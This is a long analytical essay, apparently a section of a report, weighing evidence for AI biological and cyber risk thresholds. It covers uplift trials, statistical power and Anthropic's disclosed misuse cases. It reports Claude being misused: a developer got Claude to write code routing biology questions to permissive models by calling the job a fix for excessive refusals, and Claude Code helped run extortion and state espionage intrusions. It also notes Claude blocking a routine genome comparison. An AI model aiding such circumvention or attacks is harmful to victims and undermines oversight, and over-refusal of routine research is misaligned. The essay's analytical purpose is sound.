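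The AI Action Plan is the hardest case for the accelerationists to explain. The Trump administration published it in July 2025, and Sacks was one of its three signatories. The plan said that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and the development of biological and other weapons. It also warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens, and proposed stricter screening of DNA orders. A month earlier, the administration had renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", including biosecurity and chemical weapons.

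These officials had strong political reasons to drop a concern that they thought effective altruists had invented. They dropped other things, including the word "safety" from the institute's name. They may have absorbed the concern from EA-funded research without noticing, since RAND and others had been briefing Washington about it for years. But Sacks cannot easily treat biological and cyber risks as products of the "Doomer Industrial Complex" after putting his name to a plan that describes them as serious.

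Meta's framework set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, even though the company had a commercial interest in giving away model weights and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, was among the best-known critics of predictions of AI catastrophe. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework in turn, so by 2025 ideas were moving in both directions.

However, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all promised in Seoul to publish thresholds, in a format that owed much to ARC Evals. Their frameworks therefore provide little evidence about whether companies would have invented thresholds unprompted. They are better evidence of which dangers a company chooses to list when it has to list some. All three frameworks list biology and cyber operations.

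Autonomy has a more mixed record. Meta set no threshold for it, and neither CAISI's stated priorities nor the Action Plan's list of weapons and cyberattacks included AI that escapes human control. Microsoft, xAI and the Shanghai laboratory covered it in some form, as did China's official AI safety framework, which a government standards committee published in 2024 and extended in 2025. The idea that machines might improve themselves beyond human control goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. But the people who turned it into tests a company could run came largely from the network around ARC, and thresholds for AI research come mostly from the same people.

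Without effective altruist money, the large developers would probably still have adopted some restrictions on biological and cyber misuse, perhaps later and with less testing. They might have described them as ordinary product safety or national security measures and made no promise about future models. Thresholds for autonomy and AI research would probably have come much later, or only after an incident. Fewer outside evaluators would have existed, and companies or governments would have had to pay for them. An evaluator that depends on fees from the company it tests has a more direct conflict of interest than METR does.

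So the first premise counts most against the autonomy and AI research thresholds, where the threat models are also least developed. A reader who wants to discount for EA influence has reason to discount those two heavily until other groups have repeated the tests behind them, and to discount the biology and cyber thresholds much less.

### The money behind the critics

The critics have wealthy backers too. Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen helped start, announced more than $100 million in commitments at its launch in August 2025. METR raised $71 million in the first part of 2026. Although the fund supports candidates and METR tests models, the sums make it hard to present the critics as outsiders taking on a rich establishment.

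Johnston names several other promoters of the attacks on AI safety in September, including Innovation Council Action, a political advocacy group; Alliance for the Future, which campaigns against regulation and does not disclose its donors; and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He concedes that the safety side also has many well-funded groups, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. His evidence mostly concerns affiliations and patterns of posting, and does not establish who paid for which post.

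The same standard should apply to Andreessen's firm. It invests in AI companies that would benefit from lighter rules, which is a reason to check its claims about the cost of safeguards. Bass's post should be treated the same way, since readers can check his arithmetic without knowing who, if anyone, supports him.

Some of the criticisms would exist without industry money. 1a3orn and academics such as Kapoor and Narayanan demanded an internet comparison well before Leading the Future existed. Some of the distrust of effective altruism would also exist without that money. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, described the popular ideas of effective altruists and the related rationalist and longtermist communities as a mix of "absurd and nonsensical" notions. Its writer worried that so many people who predict catastrophe come from that world, but refused to conclude that "AI is fine".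 By contrast, the claim that the dangers are a hoax has come mainly from politicians and people close to the industry, and it conflicts with the administration's own plan.

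## What biological uplift studies have measured

The accelerationists' third premise is that a model's knowledge of biology does not show that anyone could use that knowledge to make a weapon. Uplift studies test this by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic argues for this design because quizzing a model cannot show whether its knowledge helps people in practice, and because a model should be compared with the most accessible alternative.

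Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so every study uses a substitute: a written plan, a set of exam questions, or laboratory work with harmless materials. The measured uplift has depended a good deal on the substitute.

### Plans on paper

RAND and OpenAI published the first large comparisons in January 2024. RAND's planning exercise found no significant effect. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks on the stages of making a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. The GPT-4 users scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. RAND had taken effective altruist money and OpenAI was testing its own product, so if anything they had opposite reasons to slant their results.

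Anthropic found a larger effect in a 2025 trial that it funded itself. It hired participants through two contractors and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which Deloitte then graded. The group with only internet access averaged 25%. The group that also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much, though Anthropic reported that every participant still ran into critical failures. The groups had only eight to ten members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which lists no trial of this kind for the other six developers it covers.

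Anthropic had set its threshold for this trial at 2.8 times the internet group's score, which works out to 70%. Opus 4 scored below that, at 63% plus or minus 13 points. Because the range reaches 76%, the trial could not rule out a true effect above the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, scored 42% plus or minus 11 points, so the top of its range, 53%, was well below the threshold. These results are consistent with Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution but not to Sonnet 4.

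Outsiders can check little of this. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' tests for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They pointed out that Anthropic had not published its grading scheme or explained how it chose its cut-offs. One cut-off, for "significant additional risk", was five times the internet group's score, or 125%, which no plan could reach if the maximum score is 100%.

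Anthropic also gave Opus 4 a series of tests without human participants, and the results were mixed.

| Test | Result that would meet Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, on solving problems in laboratory work | At least 22.1%, the average of expert virologists | Met, but the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had met it too |
| Questions on biological weapons by Deloitte staff | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | Better on 17 |
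| Four parts of LAB-Bench, a general test of biology research skills | At or above human level on all four | At or above human level on three |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | For at least one pathogen, a workable design that escapes several screening methods | Designs either worked or escaped screening, but none did both |

Of these four thresholds, Opus 4 met only the one for the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg consider that test more informative than the other common ones, because its questions draw on practical experience and people cannot simply look up the answers. They argue that a model that does badly on such a test probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add risk, because an exam leaves out most of the difficulties of real work. A developer that relies on exams therefore has no obvious way to show that a precaution is unnecessary once its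 models outscore the experts.

Anthropic's later decisions build on its decision about Opus 4. The company said in its February report that it had since required the same safeguards for any model of similar or greater general ability, as judged by automated tests. It did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6. So when Anthropic treats a newer model as able to help novices make known weapons, it is relying partly on a two-day writing exercise with eight to ten people per group.

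### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Until recently, researchers had tested hands-on work only in a few laboratory studies, which were short or had at most ten participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial, which they ran from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main kinds of work involved. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the filters that block dangerous questions.

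Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff assessing them did not know which group each came from.

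The main outcome, which the researchers had registered beforehand, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table shows the share of each group that completed each task, calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published.

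| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

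Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The people with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where they also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was statistically significant (80% against 63%). But this is modest evidence, because the researchers examined several outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons and tested only for improvement.

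After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. For the whole core sequence, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.3.

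The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons count many of the same people repeatedly and are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. Still, they suggest that models helped novices get started and get further, even if few finished.

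The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, paid for the trial together with Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. One of the two senior authors worked at METR, and staff from several AI companies helped with the design. An accelerationist could place many of these people in the network that Sacks complained about. The researchers still chose their main outcome in advance and reported that models had not improved it. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the pass mark for producing a virus.

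### What a trial of this size could detect

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the models had no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence. The experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. Far fewer people finished in either group, which left the trial with much less statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect).

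Suppose that models truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and that each group had 76 people. The true difference is then 0.066. The standard error, which measures how much the observed difference varies by chance, is

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 76] ≈ 0.048.

The true difference is therefore about 1.37 standard errors. In a conventional two-sided test, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the observed difference would have to be larger than the true one by more than 0.59 standard errors through chance. That happens about 28% of the time, so a trial of this size would miss a real doubling in nearly three cases out of four.

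To detect the doubling 80% of the time, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.176 / 0.066² ≈ 320 people,

where 0.176 is the sum of the two products in the first formula. That makes about 640 people in all, four times as many as took part.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one. On the same approximation, it would detect the doubling of the rate about 39% of the time and would need about 250 people per group. They calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate only to about 12.4%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the true rate of finishing the sequence were only 1.4 times as high, a two-sided test would need about 1,600 people per group.

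The completion rates of 5.2% with models and 6.6% without are therefore weak evidence that models do not help. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because the interval for the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62. The forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would finish, but even the ratio they expected, 2.25 (27% against 12%), falls inside that interval.

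A modest effect may still be worth preventing, depending on what the safeguard costs. Suppose a catastrophic attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and models multiply this chance by 1.4. The added risk of 0.04 percentage points is just enough to justify a safeguard that costs $200 million a year and prevents half of a $1 trillion loss. If the safeguard cost society $20 billion a year, the original chance of an attack would have to be 10% a year to justify it, which is hard to reconcile with how rare such attacks have been.

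### Novices answering questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work that people can do entirely at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from six written tests, switching between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming skills attempted longer problems, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

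The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, between three and four times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with models, compared with 31.0% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was molecular biology, where they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

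The comparison with experts probably makes the novices look better than it should, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. An expert with an afternoon and a library might have done much better.

Models did not help on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given participants the scientific paper behind the problem, and suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If they are right, much of what the models contributed elsewhere was finding and digesting the right source. But this result may not be reliable, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

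The study has other weaknesses. All the written tests relied on the same ten people. They alternated between conditions rather than being randomly assigned, they knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, which may have made them better than average at using one. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, or at SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test and has received effective altruist grants. Another group should repeat the study, but the effect is so large that these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it.

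Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with access to models had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. This claim is much weaker because they looked for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote, so anyone who never mentioned safeguards counted as having had no trouble. Exam questions are also probably less likely to trigger a filter than requests for help with a weapon.

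### Why better answers did not become finished work

Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain why their results differ. The small size of the laboratory trial explains only part of the difference. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the core sequence by 4.16, about 23% of the people who had them, or 17 or 18 people, would have finished, but only four did. A rise from 6.6% to 23% is a ratio of about 3.4, above the top of the trial's interval. So the models almost certainly helped novices less with laboratory work than with answering questions.

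The most likely reason is that laboratory work takes more than finding the right answer, which is all an exam question requires. Someone with the right instructions for growing cells still has to keep them alive for weeks. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

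A mistake also matters more in a laboratory project than on an exam, where a wrong answer loses one mark. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to assemble DNA, the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for supplies sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Participants who could not assemble the DNA could not complete the core sequence, however well their cells were growing.

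Novices also failed to make full use of the models. On most of the tests for which Zhang and colleagues had figures, a model alone beat novices using models. The best model scored 49.2% on molecular biology, almost twice the novices' score. People who don't know a subject have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one, and may discard the good one. For the same reason, testing a model alone tends to overstate what a novice can do with it.

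In the laboratory, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. But those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped. Over the eight weeks, participants with access came to think the models were helping them less, while those without it grew more confident that a model would have helped.

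Neither group of volunteers closely matches an attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they also barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and ended the study after eight weeks. Ho and Berg had warned in 2025 that a laboratory study could overstate uplift by providing the infrastructure, and could understate it because real attackers have more time and determination.

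### The evidence on newer models

Hong and colleagues finished their trial on August 22, 2025, and most of the developers' later evidence comes from written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 22.1%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 39.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 48.3%. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an outsider's notes on Anthropic's system card. The nine-point rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is a sign of progress, but it doesn't measure how much more a novice could do in a laboratory.

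The same notes describe a trial in which people used models to plan virology work. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. In another exercise, the assessors found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. These figures are second-hand. The difference between the two groups in the trial measures progress between models, not uplift over using the internet alone, and covers only written plans.

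Anthropic made a stronger claim in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, writing that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The two 2026 studies can neither support nor refute the uplift claim, because they tested novices and Anthropic was describing teams with money and expertise. The claim is plausible because such teams already have people who can do the laboratory work and recognise a wrong answer, which the novices could not. But a controlled trial with trained scientists would be much better evidence than a company's judgement.

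Anthropic said in February that it remained significantly uncertain about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters, and its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It also expects a non-expert would need a model's help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, which a two-day planning exercise cannot reproduce.

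Ho and Berg reached a similar view in June 2025. They concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions because the tests could not rule this out. They also noted that developers may have a commercial reason to test or report too little.

The laboratory trial has since made one part of the danger look smaller. Its participants had Opus 4, the model that prompted Anthropic's precaution, and its main competitors, but few could finish the core tasks even in an already equipped laboratory. This supports the accelerationists' third premise for the models of mid-2025, which scored highly on virology tests but did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

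The trial by Hong and colleagues is a weaker guide to the models of late 2026. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and point out that newer models built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. Those errors were a major reason participants struggled to assemble DNA. If general-purpose models have improved in the same way, a repeat of the trial could produce a different result, though the manual work would still be difficult.

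Ho and Berg suggested that developers might run such in-depth studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. The cost depends on what the researchers measure. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to confirm the gain in the success rate for growing cells, from 55% to 69%. But most novices in the 2025 trial grew cells without a model. They got stuck on assembling DNA and producing a virus. So few people succeed at those tasks that a trial testing whether models help with them has to be much larger.

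## Biological misuse recorded in real use

The accelerationists' second premise is that nobody has observed the harms named in the thresholds. For biology, nothing Anthropic had published by September 2026 contradicts this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on September 10, describes five research projects and no attack. The company believes it is the first public evidence from any private company that people may have misused its products for biological weapons work. However, Anthropic's records cover only its own users, so they would not include an attacker who used another company's model or an open-weight one.

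### Five projects on Claude

Anthropic disrupted the five projects between December 2025 and August 2026, along with cyber operations, fraud and surveillance. It chose its examples because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists, and did not claim that they intended harm. By its account, they all got around its ban on access from certain countries. None used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

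| Research | What raised suspicion | What the biology filters did | Model | Claude's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application on changes that help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity | A military institute would do the work; the request came through a platform that hid its users | Blocked every request for the application | Not named | Later, editing of research documents |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | The researcher hid their location and identity; the virus could gain pandemic potential | Kept the work off stronger models, according to Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Limited and mostly clerical |
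| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | A reseller supplied the access; a state-linked laboratory planned to use live virus | Let it through | Claude Opus 5 | Drafted the whole application |
| Atlas of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | A state supported the work; some toxins could paralyse people | Mostly let it through | Not named | Helped build the atlas and software |
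| Redesign of toxins by computer | The researcher wanted progress reports to a national programme kept vague | Mostly let it through | Not named | Helped with the research and co-wrote the reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated even though the filter had stopped everything, because the application described civilian researchers who would do the work at a military institute.

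Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform disguised their locations and used a service that keeps no record of what users write. Its developer had also set up a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and got Claude to write much of the code by describing the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains.

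In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Viruses of this kind have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between people, so a version that did would be extremely dangerous. All the messages went to models in Anthropic's weakest class, which the company attributes to the filters on its stronger models. An outsider can't rule out other reasons, such as cost. One of the models was Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left without its stronger protections in May 2025. If the company is right that the model gave "primarily clerical assistance", that decision did little damage here. But this is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company had no comparison with a similar researcher working without a model.

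Opus 5 gave much more help with the orthopoxvirus application. In about an hour it drafted the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and contingency plans. The scientists proposed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene that shuts down one of the body's defences, so the work did not trigger the filters. Someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that gene's effect could use the same findings. Anthropic did not estimate how much Opus 5 had improved the application. A team with access to a high-containment laboratory presumably knows how to apply for a grant, so the most obvious benefit was the time saved.

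Anthropic designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons, so they did not block the two toxin projects, in which researchers were working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. In the redesign project, the researcher told Claude to be vague about the identity of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins. The instruction is suspicious, though scientists are sometimes vague about unpublished work for ordinary reasons.

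Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science". Some had notable potential for harm as well as good, but Anthropic did not say how many. Because the search targeted state institutions, it could not show how often lone amateurs ask Claude for help with a pathogen.

### How scientists read the cases

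Some of the coverage was more dramatic than the evidence. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, published in *The New York Times*, Volz wrote of "several potential plots" but also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon, according to insider.gr's *Anthropic*. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, credited the company with blocking "five concerning chats", but Claude did much of the work in most of these cases, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

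Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many, and perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology. Dnews's *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* (2026), a Greek account of the *Science* article, reports his reasoning that virologists often put naturally occurring mutations into a suitable virus, or a laboratory stand-in for one, to learn what the mutations do. This description fits the chikungunya proposal less well than the others, because its applicants planned to select more harmful variants in live animals.

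Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays on risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, took nearly the opposite view in *Anthropic Park*. He thinks the only reason to do such work on chikungunya today is "to threaten or do harm". The bird flu project puzzled him because other scientists had published similar experiments more than a decade earlier. If the methods are already in the journals, Claude's part in the project added less risk.

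Dnews reported that one of the experts interviewed, Gregory Koblentz, had discussed the users' efforts to hide, although Wain-Hobson complained in a later essay that none had. Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that scientists in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude have an obvious reason to disguise their location. He added that armies in many countries pay for research on infectious disease. The concealment is therefore weaker evidence of bad intent than it first appears. In the chikungunya and orthopoxvirus cases, a platform or reseller also did some of the hiding, and the scientists may not have known how it was done.

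Koblentz said it was "not possible to determine" whether the research was linked to a state weapons programme. To find out, he would look at the researchers' publications, their institution's affiliations, their funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Anthropic may know some of this, but readers who do not know the country or the institution cannot check.

Marc Eloit, a retired Institut Pasteur virologist, saw nothing in the examples that people couldn't have achieved without AI. But he thought AI made the methods accessible to more people, and he considered the risk of entirely new ways to make a virus more harmful "very real". The five cases provide little evidence about wider access, because everyone in them was already a scientist.

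Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told *The New York Times* that current chatbots do not greatly change the threat from biological weapons, but that models specialising in biology might. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic but did not work on its report, warned that people may be overestimating what today's models can do for someone with bad intentions, but she wants companies to keep publishing real incidents.

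Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has been more worried. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes conversations he shared with *The New York Times*, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave information that could help an attacker. The conversations are evidence of what chatbots will tell an expert who is probing them, but they don't show that anyone has used the answers to do harm.

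### Experts and the novice threat model

The concern behind CB-1 is that a model could turn a novice into an attacker. These cases do not show that Claude can do this, because the users had training, colleagues and sometimes laboratories. The cases are closer to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but clerical help for an influenza researcher falls well short of replacing scarce experts.

A request that Google described to the BBC fits the novice threat model better. According to Wain-Hobson, someone tried to get Gemini to provide a "complete, step-by-step technical guide" to making weaponised biological agents. Anthropic argues that users who are this open about their malice are often unsophisticated, since a skilled user would hide it. The request suggests that the people in this threat model exist, but it does not show that they could have followed such a guide or that any harm occurred.

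Some biosecurity specialists worry more about skilled users of AI than about novices. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, argued in May that the bigger risk is a capable person who uses an AI agent to adapt biological software and develop a new pathogen. In the venom project, the researcher similarly used Claude to build software that could generate new toxins, though toxins don't spread from person to person. Developers have less experience testing for this kind of help. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but said that level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models. Records of expert users' requests could make those tests more realistic.

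Accelerationists can cite the chikungunya case to support Andreessen's claim that restraint won't work. The platform's developer responded to Claude's refusals by sending scientists' questions to another company's model. If that model was as capable as Claude, Anthropic's filter achieved very little. If it was weaker, the filter still reduced the help available, as Anthropic believes happened with bird flu. Anthropic did not name the competing models, so readers cannot tell which happened.

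Andersen told *Science* that Claude may block a routine request to compare the genomes of two strains of Ebola. Yet Claude drafted an entire application for work with live orthopoxviruses. The requests may have gone to different models, but it is hard to justify allowing the application and refusing the comparison on grounds of danger.

Developers can point out that state-linked scientists went to trouble to use American models for research that could serve a weapons programme. This makes it more credible that people in such institutions would seek a model's help with dangerous pathogens, which is one step in a threat model for states. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An honest scientist can therefore contribute to a weapon without knowing it. The example also makes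 suspicion hard to disprove, because a secret programme and innocent researchers would both produce innocent-looking research. Only evidence from outside the conversations, of the kind Koblentz listed, could distinguish them.

Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably judge intent in highly technical work, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. It also wants providers to retain enough data to spot misuse. The evidence supports these measures better than blocking more topics, because in the toxin cases the same request could have come from a drug company. One difficulty with verification is that somebody has to decide whom to trust. David Gillum of Arizona State University asked how much power private technology companies should have over which research AI may support. Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of King's College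 London want governments to regulate access to powerful models for biological research.

Anthropic's account is also weak because the company itself selected the cases, judged how suspicious they were and estimated how much Claude helped. Better filters would not fix this. Anthropic had a good reason to leave out names, because identifying scientists it had not accused of anything could endanger them. It did share its chikungunya findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. A few independent virologists and biosecurity specialists could read the conversations in confidence and publish their own estimate of how much Claude contributed. Until then, the cases are better evidence that state-linked scientists want to use these models than of how much the models help them.

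## Cyber thresholds and the record of AI-assisted attacks

Cyber operations offer the best chance to compare developers' forecasts with events, because criminals and spies have already used AI models against real victims. The accelerationists' second premise is false here if harm means stolen data and extortion, but it still holds for what OpenAI calls severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

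### What the thresholds forecast

A capability threshold includes a forecast that severe harm becomes possible once a model has a certain ability. OpenAI's High level covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Because skilled hackers are scarce, a model that does their work would let one group run many more attacks. A model reaches Critical if it can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

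Neither definition gives a date or a number of attacks, so events can test only the underlying claims that attackers would delegate skilled work to models and that severe losses could follow. Much of the evidence comes from investigators at Anthropic, whose own policy has no cyber threshold.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal took social security numbers, bank details, patients' records and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents. Claude helped during the break-ins, analysed the victims' finances to estimate what each could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding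 $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

The theft is observed harm whether or not anyone paid, and Anthropic could trace Claude's part in it from the account's activity. How much Claude added is less clear. Anthropic thought the attacks would have been harder and slower for one person working by hand. That is plausible, but criminals ran such schemes before they had AI.

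In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

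Those percentages leave out the preparation. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which took intensive human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He estimated that without Claude, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. GTG-1002 therefore came close to OpenAI's High threshold without clearly reaching it. Skilled people built the system, chose the targets and approved each escalation, and the group is known to have got into only a few of its targets.

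Anthropic wrote that its tests had shown cyber abilities doubling in six months and that it had predicted further growth, but that it was struck by how quickly attackers had used these abilities at scale. This counts somewhat in favour of the company's forecasting. But continued growth is easy to predict, and that prediction alone cannot be used to estimate how many people will be harmed.

Security specialists disagreed about the report's value. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it described off-the-shelf techniques and gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check their systems for the same attacker. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity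 and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks. But she in effect asked for evidence of marginal risk, saying that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had speeded up and which ordinary tools would have done as well.

Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that Claude's invented results might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. He still thought that AI-enabled attacks would continue. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch the group, and suspected that it wanted publicity. If she is right, groups that want secrecy may be using models that no American company can monitor.

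### A year of banned accounts

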